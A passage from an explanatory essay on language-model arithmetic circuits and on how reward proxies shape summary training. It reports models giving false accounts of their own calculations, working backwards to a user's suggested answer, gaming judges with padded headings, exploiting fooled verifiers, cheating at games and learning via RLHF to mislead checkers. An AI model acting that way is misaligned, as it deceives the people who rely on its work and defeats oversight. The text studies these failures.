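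The failures don't necessarily apply to language models either, because the worked examples in their training text may give them some of the help that written steps gave Bai and colleagues' network. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a fairly small model from scratch on arithmetic worked out in Indonesian sentences, following a method that teachers use with children. The model got over 80% of new problems right. It first followed the written procedure and only later began to recall intermediate results directly, which is the opposite order to the clock network. GPT-5.5's high reported accuracy on four-digit multiplication, apparently without written steps, also suggests that the stall isn't a limit on networks in general.

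Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large models carry digits the way their networks do. They note that Lindsey and colleagues found something quite different in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

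## What does a large language model compute when it adds, and can it say so?

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add from ordinary text, and no one has reported choosing its training sums to include the hard carries. Several open models learned the same way, and researchers can study them more closely because anyone can download them and alter their parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined single neurons, the smallest units in the layers that process each position separately, in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers gave none of these models extra training in arithmetic.

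### Finding the parts that calculate

The problems were as short as possible, such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers ran from 0 to 300, so each was a single token. The answer was also a single token, so the model could not write out any steps.

To find which parts of a model are involved in arithmetic, the researchers ran it on 226 − 68 but replaced one part's activity with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the swap made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part helped produce the answer.

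In the smaller Llama model, six of about a thousand attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, were enough for addition. Three of them copied the first number, the operation sign and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the later layers worked out the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the activity at that position only from about the 16th of the model's 32 layers onward. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which a classifier did little better than guessing in the first eight layers, improved sharply around the 16th and was almost always right from the 19th.

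Nikankin and colleagues then replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average over many problems. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's score for the right answer. Even when they kept only 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, the model could still calculate.

### How partial rules add up

Each of these neurons activates when the input has a certain pattern and then raises the scores of certain tokens. One neuron in Llama responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Another responded to numbers ending in 2 or 7, and another to subtractions whose answer was a multiple of 8. A neuron that responded to sums with a 6 in the tens place raised the scores of 164 and 163, but also of 464 and 363, so on its own it did not determine the hundreds digit.

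Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". An invented example shows how such a collection can single out one number. Suppose that a model has to add 47 and 38, and that four rules apply:

- a number in the forties plus one in the thirties gives 70 to 89;
- if both numbers are in the upper half of their tens, the sum is between 80 and 99;
- an odd number plus an even one is odd;
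- a number that is 2 above a multiple of 5, plus one that is 3 above, gives a multiple of 5.

Each rule adds one point to every answer it allows.

| Possible answer | 70 to 89 | 80 to 99 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 87 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 85 gets four points, although no rule contains the fact that 47 + 38 = 85. Without the rule about odd numbers, 80 and 85 would tie, and the model would get the sum right about half the time.

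The researchers found this sort of partial damage in real models. They sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types, such as "answer in this range" or "first number even", and 91% fitted at least one type. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems where that type applied, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because other types still favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the types that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

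Llama had more neurons with rules that applied, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but their combined effect boosted the right answer slightly less.

Pythia's developers published snapshots of the model from different stages of training. The earliest snapshot with some skill at arithmetic already relied on heuristics, and more of the heuristics found in the final model appeared as training continued. Pythia showed no change like the one Nanda and colleagues saw in their clock network, which moved from stored answers to a general method.

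Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as memorised rules, but this understates what some of them do. A neuron that responds whenever a sum is between 240 and 270 has to combine both numbers in some way, and it responds to thousands of different pairs, so it is already doing a rough sort of addition. The researchers also chose the types of heuristic by hand and counted a neuron as fitting one if about 60% of its strongest responses matched, so the neurons' behaviour is a good deal less tidy than the labels suggest.

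### Spirals and separate digits

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a much more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model. They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase. Height increases with the number, while the position around the helix repeats, for instance every ten numbers. The helix combines several circles that repeat at different intervals, so it contains both a number's rough size and its remainders. The models then appear to add by rotation, much as the clock networks do. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of ten, a turn of nine steps from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 95.

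The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using a circular pattern that repeats every two numbers, and a neuron that responds to a range could be using the helix's height. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating patterns but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not determine exactly how the network gets from the helices of two numbers to the helix of their sum.

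The helix also matters more in some models than in others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the patterns of activity that control a model's answer, then kept only the ones that looked most like circles. These had 84% of the full effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that different groups of neurons process the units, tens and hundreds in the models they studied, even when a model reads a three-digit number as one token. Changing the activity of the tens group can change the tens digit of the answer without affecting the other digits. Addition and subtraction use mostly different groups. Among the 100 most important neurons for each digit position, the two operations shared about 19% for the units, 9% for the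 tens and 20% for the hundreds.

Separate digit groups would be enough for sums without carries. The interventions still worked when they created a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues suggest that another mechanism handles carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds traces of such a mechanism by training simple classifiers to read the digits, the carries and the total of each column from a model's activity. It treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry, and a digit that is one too high as a carry added where none was needed.

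*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether Olmo 3 7B uses carries when it adds. The model's developers published the versions from each stage of its later training. Classifiers could read the carries from the model's activity, but that doesn't show that the model uses them. Dalton therefore took pairs of sums that differed in whether a certain column received a carry and swapped the relevant activity, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. The more elaborate of two swapping methods produced exactly the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs in the final version of the model and 1.6% in an early version, while the simpler method never did.

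Quirke and colleagues could switch a single carry in their small networks and change exactly the right digit. According to Dalton, nobody has done the equivalent in a large language model, which would mean changing a digit and having the model pass on the right carry. Perhaps large models spread the carry over many places, or the swap was made in the wrong place. Olmo was also writing out its working during the swap. If it had already written that it carried 1, it could read the carry back from its own text, and changing an internal copy might make little difference.

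### How Haiku gets to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by following its features, which need not correspond to single neurons. They tested each feature on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 to see what it responds to.

On the path that estimates the size, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

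Neither path carries a 1. The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to 8, and the answer has a 9 in the tens place only because the estimate is closer to 95 than to 85. An estimate that was off by more than 5 would give the wrong tens digit, even if the last digit was correct. One would expect a method of this kind to make the close-carry errors seen in longer sums.

The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. But Haiku also uses it in text that isn't posed as a sum. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a table of astronomical measurements gives the start and end of each observation. One observation starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature activates where the model has to predict the end, at minute 45.

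In another example, the text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. A stored list of answers to written sums would not help with citations. To use the feature here, the model also has to determine that the year requires an addition and which numbers to add. The researchers haven't traced how it does this.

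Haiku can also keep a result for later. It correctly supplies 27 when a line of code compares (4 + 5) × 3 with a missing number. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model then uses the 9 as an intermediate result instead of writing it.

These examples are some of the method's successes. The researchers say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The changed year in the citation is stronger evidence than the diagram because it came from the real model rather than the simplified copy used for tracing.

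### Is a collection of rules an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use something between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. Whether this method falls short of an algorithm in kind or only in degree depends on which sums it is supposed to cover.

An algorithm is a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. A collection of heuristics that correctly added every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 would therefore be an algorithm for those sums. The smaller Llama model gets 97% of them right, so it differs from such an algorithm in degree.

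The school method also relies on stored facts, namely the hundred sums of two single digits. What it adds is a way to use the same facts again in the next column, however many columns there are. A heuristic about ranges can't be reused like that. Sums up to 1,000 need about 33 ranges of 30 numbers each, and sums up to a million would need about 33,000. So for numbers of any length, the two do differ in kind. (The rule that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 is different again, because it is true of whole numbers of every length.)

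When a model answers immediately, its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. It can repeat a step without limit only by writing out its working. Problems with one-token numbers and one-token answers don't require this, so they can't show whether a model also has a repeatable method. Nikankin and colleagues add that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

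Another reason for caution is that a single method can look like a collection of separate rules when neurons are examined one at a time. Someone who examined one of McCracken and colleagues' clock networks this way would find only responses to groups of nearby numbers and could easily call it a bag of heuristics, although together the neurons follow one simple principle. Nobody has shown that the heuristics in Llama fit together so neatly, and some fail to respond when they should, which suggests that they don't. But a list of what single neurons do can't rule out that they follow a common principle.

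Some heuristics are a sign of understanding. Most teachers would be pleased if a pupil saw that 36 + 59 must be odd and a little under 100, but they would be less pleased if this were her only method.

### One number in several forms

A pupil who understands addition can recognise the same sum in a story or a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They listed the most important neurons for each form and kept those on all three lists. In the later layers, these shared neurons were enough for nearly normal addition and subtraction. Removing them made the calculations fail, whereas removing the same number of random neurons did little harm.

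Accuracy still depended heavily on a problem's form. The smallest model got 21.0% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. The researchers therefore took problems that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

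Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from a different circuit. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its 97% figure suggests. The shared neurons are in the later layers, where the model is already forming the answer, so copying their activity may just copy the answer. That would show that the failed run could still produce the right number, but not why it produced the wrong one. The results on heuristics are also more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons fitted exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms, although most of the others partly overlapped.

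Juan and colleagues compared different ways Gemma can arrive at the same number. It can get 52 from 17 + 35 or from 91 − 39, and the problem can be typed text or a picture. For each of the four combinations, the researchers searched for a small set of patterns in the network's activity that, when swapped between two problems, should also swap the answers.

The patterns for typed problems carried over only partly to pictures, and the same was true in reverse. Used unchanged on the same operation, they had on average 53.2% of the effect of the patterns found for the kind of input being tested. When the researchers rotated and rescaled them, this rose to 91.4%. The two sets of patterns are a bit like two maps of the same town that match once one is turned and enlarged.

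Since Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, the match might have come only from preparing to write the same first digit. Juan and colleagues therefore separated the patterns that determine the next digit from the rest. The rest still distinguished the numbers and affected the digit after next. Suppose the answer is 52. Replacing these remaining patterns with those from a problem whose answer is 57 leaves the first digit as 5 but changes the most likely second digit from 2 to 7. This worked in 77.6% of cases, so the model usually has both digits before it writes the first. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, behaved the same way.

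These findings concern the result of a calculation rather than how Gemma calculates it, since the same patterns appeared when the researchers merely asked it to repeat 43. The experiment is good evidence that the model connects the different ways a number can come up, which is what Beckmann and Queloz mean by conceptual understanding. It is much weaker evidence about how Gemma adds, and it covers only numbers from 0 to 99.

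### A right answer with a wrong explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the longer exchange in which Haiku claimed to have carried the 1, and found the same two paths leading to 95. So the different wording of the question hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

People give wrong explanations of this kind too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer the cause of their choice from common ideas about why people choose things, rather than observing it. In several experiments, outsiders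 who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same reasons as the people who had been in it.

Haiku's explanation looks very similar, since almost any writer would explain adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. But people are often better at reporting how they did a sum than why they chose a pair of stockings. The psychologist Robert Siegler found in 1987 that when young children said they had counted up from the larger number, the time they took depended on the size of the smaller one, as it should if they were right. Counting up involves steps that a child can notice and remember.

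Haiku had finished the calculation before it was asked to explain it, but that didn't rule out a true explanation. A language model keeps the activity from earlier positions in the text and uses it when writing later tokens. Gemma's second digit, for example, came from activity that the network had stored before it wrote the first. So some information about how Haiku had worked out 95 was probably still there, even though it had learned to explain sums from people's explanations.

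The same description can be true of an answer that a model works out in writing, if the model uses the carries it writes down. Dalton tested this by blocking Olmo's access to individual statements in its own working. In the last two of the three versions tested, blocking statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking random statements did. This shows that those two versions use their written carries. Doing so doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since Dalton found that one of them depended on the carries without a comparable gain in accuracy.

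Written steps can also be made up. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If the user had suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to write steps leading to it. By contrast, when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied.

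### Explaining a rule and failing to use it

Haiku added correctly but described its method wrongly, and the reverse also happens. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model answered that 9.11 is larger because 90 hundredths are more than 11, which proves the opposite. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, which is what you get if you borrow 1 to subtract the decimals and forget to take it from the 9. But when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the model explained the procedure correctly and got the right result using the same two numbers as an example.

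Zhang thinks this gap is built into language models, in part because a token's initial representation mixes all its uses. Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". In the same model, the representation of "10" was much closer to that of "1" than to that of "9". That may well explain the trouble with 9.11. But the initial representation is only the input to the first layer, and Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in that layer of Llama 3 that already pick out numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8.

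Zhang also argues that the layers that produce the answer can't multiply exactly, so they must store patterns instead. The first claim is mathematically correct for the type of layer Zhang considers, but a network doesn't need an exact product. It only has to give the right token a higher score than any other, and an approximation can do that every time. The clock networks get all their sums right with approximate methods, and Bai and colleagues trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly.

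Zhang also measured how similar the activity in each layer of Llama 2 was to the final result, using ten additions and ten multiplications. The similarity rose gradually, from about 0.07 to 0.48. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model fits patterns and doesn't calculate, but a network that carried out an exact algorithm over several layers could produce the same gradual rise. The 9.11 example is good evidence that a model can explain a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out, but Zhang hasn't shown that models must fail in this way.

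In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) measured how often models define a concept correctly but fail to use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to use it by classifying, producing or editing examples. In their best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

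The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their failure scores were 55% for classifying and 40% each for producing and editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that pure guessing would score 100%, which means the models got a little over a quarter of the classifications wrong. That is a high error rate for concepts they had just defined, but it is well below half.

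The researchers' main point is that if a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, its exam results aren't evidence of understanding in the way a person's are. We trust a short exam because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so someone who answers its few questions correctly can usually answer the rest. The argument is persuasive, but people are less consistent than it implies. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a concept and then fail to recognise an example of it. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different now.

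Zhang describes much the same behaviour as Mancoridis and colleagues, in which a model explains a rule well but cannot apply it. Zhang says such a model comprehends the rule but lacks competence, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues say it only appears to understand. Hills's account supports the second description, because it requires people to be able to apply what they understand.

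## What does training reward in a summary?

No program can check a summary as reliably as it can check a sum, so developers use a proxy for quality, such as the number of words the summary shares with a human-written one or a judge's approval.

### Counting shared words

For years the usual stand-in was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. It compares a summary with a reference summary by a person and counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both. If the two texts contain c and h n-grams and share m of them, a common version of the score is

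ROUGE-n = 2m / (c + h)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words they share. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose that a person summarised the trial of anti-clotting drugs as "Patients on aspirin had more clots than patients on enoxaparin." Two other summaries would score as follows:

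| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on enoxaparin had more clots than patients on aspirin | No | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Enoxaparin prevented clots better than aspirin did | Yes | 47% | 0% | 24% |

The false summary has all the right words but would lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug. The true summary states the comparison the other way round, as LLaMA did with this trial, so it shares only four words with the reference.

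Real summaries are rarely such neat reversals, and one that shares no words with the reference is probably bad. ROUGE is therefore defensible for roughly comparing systems that nobody has trained to score well on it, and researchers still report it. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), for example, reports ROUGE alongside newer measures, though ROUGE improved less than they did.

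N-gram overlap is much worse as a training target. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues at IBM built with deliberate flaws. In one, they trained models to summarise texts and rewarded only n-gram overlap. The models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful and less coherent for people. In two of the other games, the models had to discover the flaw by chance before training could reinforce it, whereas in this one training rewarded overlap from the start. IBM's post gives no figures for the loss of quality. It also presents the games as evidence that models can misbehave even when the reward is correct, but in this game the reward itself was flawed.

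Newer automatic scores also have gaps. *SUMONE* (2026) hides blocks of a long record and scores a summary by how well a model can rebuild the blocks from the summary. Copying nearly everything would be the easiest way to score well, so the reward subtracts a penalty for length. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards summaries of user information for helping to predict what the user does. In one version, the summaries focused on the user's past activities and kept little from the other sources, because those sources barely affected the prediction.

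### Learning from people's choices

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI replaced word counts with human judgement. They used posts from the forum Reddit, where writers often add a short summary marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". The method, which OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* also describes, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to predict the writers' own summaries.
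2. Show people two summaries of the same post and record which they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each summary y of a post x a score, r(x, y).
4. Train the summariser by reinforcement learning to get a high reward.

The reward model turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In the fourth step, the summariser's reward is not simply this score but

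r(x, y) − b log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the model from the first step would write the summary, p_new is the probability that the model now in training would write it, and b sets the strength of the penalty. If the two models are equally likely to write it, the logarithm and the penalty are both zero. If the new model is 100 times as likely to write it, the penalty is 4.6b.

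The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of summary that people compared. Its scores for very different texts are unreliable, and reinforcement learning is good at finding texts whose scores are too high. The penalty lowers the reward for texts that the original model would hardly ever have written, whether or not they are accurate.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate people's summaries. They also preferred summaries optimised for the reward model's score to summaries optimised for ROUGE. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the gains with openly available models.

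A larger model also did well on news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise. When length was taken into account, people rated its summaries above the reference ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models had learned "something more general about how to summarize text". Tricks that work only on Reddit posts are unlikely to explain this result, but the models could have learned a style that raters like in any kind of text.

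Stiennon and colleagues then tested the effect of too much training by optimising models to different degrees against an earlier reward model. People compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. As optimisation increased, human ratings rose at first and then fell, while the predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

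One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. No rater would have chosen the over-optimised summary, a breathless, misspelt string that claimed he was harming himself "academically" and ended with a profane plea for change. But it still mentioned his age and the gymnastics, so it was recognisably about his post.

### Why quality rises and then falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the worst output gets the highest reward. A model can produce three outputs, here called A, B and C, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, of which C has by far the most. The rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so C scores slightly higher than A.

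As an invented example, suppose the model writes A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1% before training. With OpenAI's kind of penalty, the best strategy is to multiply each share by e^(r/b) and rescale the results to total 100%.

| Strength of penalty, b | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
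| 0.005 | 48% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.002 | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Because C is rare, its 0.02 lead over A matters only once the penalty is weak enough. Until then, a developer who checked quality would have good reason to trust the reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve with language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between answers to general instructions, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

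They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the average of log(p_new / p_old) over its answers, known as the KL divergence. With d as the square root of that average, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) when the proxy picked the best of n answers

d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. After fitting it to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, they used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and it held up. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty was a disappointment, because it acted only like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance.

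Both judges in that experiment were networks, so on its own it shows only how one network's scores diverge from another's. Human ratings fell in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, which is the reason to think that people's opinions also diverge from a network's scores.

### Does current training still show it?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, √(log M) increases by only about 40%, so more comparisons help, but slowly. They used no human ratings, and they selected the best of many answers rather than training a model on the scores.

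Developers now often replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak.

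The weaker judge's mistakes almost all favoured the model. It hardly ever rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about organisation but added little content. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge could not produce a curve that rises and then falls, though a bias that grew as the answers changed could.

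*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy among the best answers. That fits the small example, in which the reward was right about A and B but wrong about A and C. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes.

Tasks with checkable answers have a related problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes to their training environments during one large run. Some external environments had leaked the answers, for instance by leaving the corrected code in a project's history. Developers can fix such leaks once they find them, which is easier than correcting a judge's taste in summaries.

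Recent evidence on summaries is thinner and mixed. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system for summarising recorded speech whose summaries sometimes repeated phrases or included made-up content, yet still got high scores from the model used to train it. Further training on preferences between its summaries reduced the problem. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes training that rewarded summaries for covering the right topics. Two of the researchers read 200 of the summaries and found no stuffing with topic words, which they credit partly to a length penalty. Their check would not have detected other ways of gaming the reward.

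### What judges like

Length is the easiest bias to measure. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the models' win rate against the reference summaries by about five percentage points. The largest model still won about 65% of comparisons, so length explained only a small part of its success. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a preference for longer responses in judgments of spoken conversations, at 12.9% for people and 17.3% for machine judges. Longer answers may be better, so some of that preference may be justified.

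Confidence is more worrying in a summary, because it can hide errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive texts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Training on human approval made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%. Someone who rates a summary without reading the whole source has the same difficulty checking it. In lecture slides on preference training, Nathan Lambert lists "verbose, confident-sounding answers" as a typical product of an over-optimised reward, though he gives no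 data.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language models used as judges prefer generated summaries to human ones, especially when the two have fewer words in common. They also prefer summaries by other, smaller models, so favouring their own work doesn't fully explain the result. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models judged summaries that included their own. Because judges may favour their own summaries, the researchers discarded the marks each model gave itself. They also shuffled the summaries, because judges can favour one for its place in the order.

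Even an unbiased judge can follow a scale that rewards the wrong thing. *SAW* (2026) has a Gemini model score each summary of a Reddit post out of ten by comparing it with the post and a human summary. A summary with nothing false and nothing important missing gets 9 or 10. One that omits a secondary detail gets 7 or 8, and one that misinterprets a secondary detail gets 5 or 6.

Suppose a model is unsure of such a detail. If we take the middle of each band, stating it correctly scores 9.5, leaving it out scores 7.5 and getting it wrong scores 5.5. A model trained on this scale would therefore score best by stating any detail that is more likely to be right than wrong. But a doctor reading about a dose would rather have no figure than one with a 40% chance of being wrong.

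### Missing the point or writing what pays?

A press officer may understand a study perfectly and still leave its limitations out of the press release, because newspapers prefer releases without them. Similarly, if training rewards broad, confident summaries, a model will learn to omit a trial's limitations whether or not it understands them. The omission is then evidence of what training rewarded, but hardly any evidence of whether the model understood the trial.

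Some evidence does connect gaming with inability. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with a judge that could be fooled, in some cases by a single bracket. They had planted such answers in the model's earlier training so that it would sometimes produce them. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on problems it had originally solved 16.6% of the time, and in none of the runs on problems it had solved 76.1% of the time. Without the planted answers, it never learned to do so.

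Much of this comes from the training method, which reinforces answers that score better than other answers to the same problem. On an easy problem, most answers earn the reward, so a trick gains little. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only answer that earns any reward. If summaries work the same way, gaming suggests that honest summaries seldom earned the reward. That may be because the model couldn't write good summaries, or because it wrote good ones that the judge marked down.

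*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in text-based games played by five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: most cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't end it. When an instruction stopped a model from cheating, a failure to understand the rule can't have been the cause, though the model may still have been unable to win honestly. IBM's researchers, however, found that models exploited flaws more often as they became more capable, which is hard to explain if they do so mainly because they lack understanding.

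Yang and colleagues' experiment separates the two explanations a little better. Their model's answers were better at step 240 than at step 600, so the later decline can't be explained by an ability the model never had. They also trained a copy while ignoring a random half or so of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick was rewarded every time. On the science questions, the copy reached a similar peak but averaged 57.4% in the last third of training, versus 50.4% for the original. The difference came mostly from criteria about content, such as comparisons and limitations. The original had drifted away from content because of what training rewarded, although it might also have lost some of the ability after enough such training.

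The clearest way to test the effect of a reward is to change only the reward. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates web pages for teaching. After training, its games looked good in screenshots but didn't work. The reward had never measured whether a game responded to the player. The developers added a test for this and retrained from the same starting model, with the same data and schedule. The version trained on the old reward had lost 36 points on games under the tougher scoring, but less than ten by the screenshot judge's scoring. On other web pages, the two versions improved by the same amount on average.

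A tester could do the same with trial reports. She would first check whether the model's summaries included limits such as "over 26 weeks" before preference training. If they did, and the limits disappeared during that training, the reward probably caused the loss. If they didn't, she could retrain the model with a reward for stating how long each trial lasted, then check whether it also included limits the new reward didn't cover, such as the dose or the patients' ages. If the model already grasped why limits matter, it should begin to include those too, after relatively few examples. Otherwise, it would probably learn only to add the number of weeks.

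Asking the model how long the trial lasted takes less work than retraining it, but is a weaker test. A right answer would show that the model can find the 26 weeks in the text, but not that it took them into account when it wrote the summary, just as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 didn't show how it had added. Retraining has a weakness too, because the new reward is another stand-in that a model could satisfy by copying every number in the report.

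## Do models grasp the texts they summarise?

Gerben Wierda, an IT architect who writes about AI, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT shortens texts rather than summarising them. Unlike shortening, summarising requires understanding the text. If he is right, we would expect a model to keep whatever takes up the most space, or whatever texts on the subject usually contain. We would also expect it to miss a main point that the author makes briefly or late, or that contradicts common belief.

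Here is an invented report with a main point of that kind:

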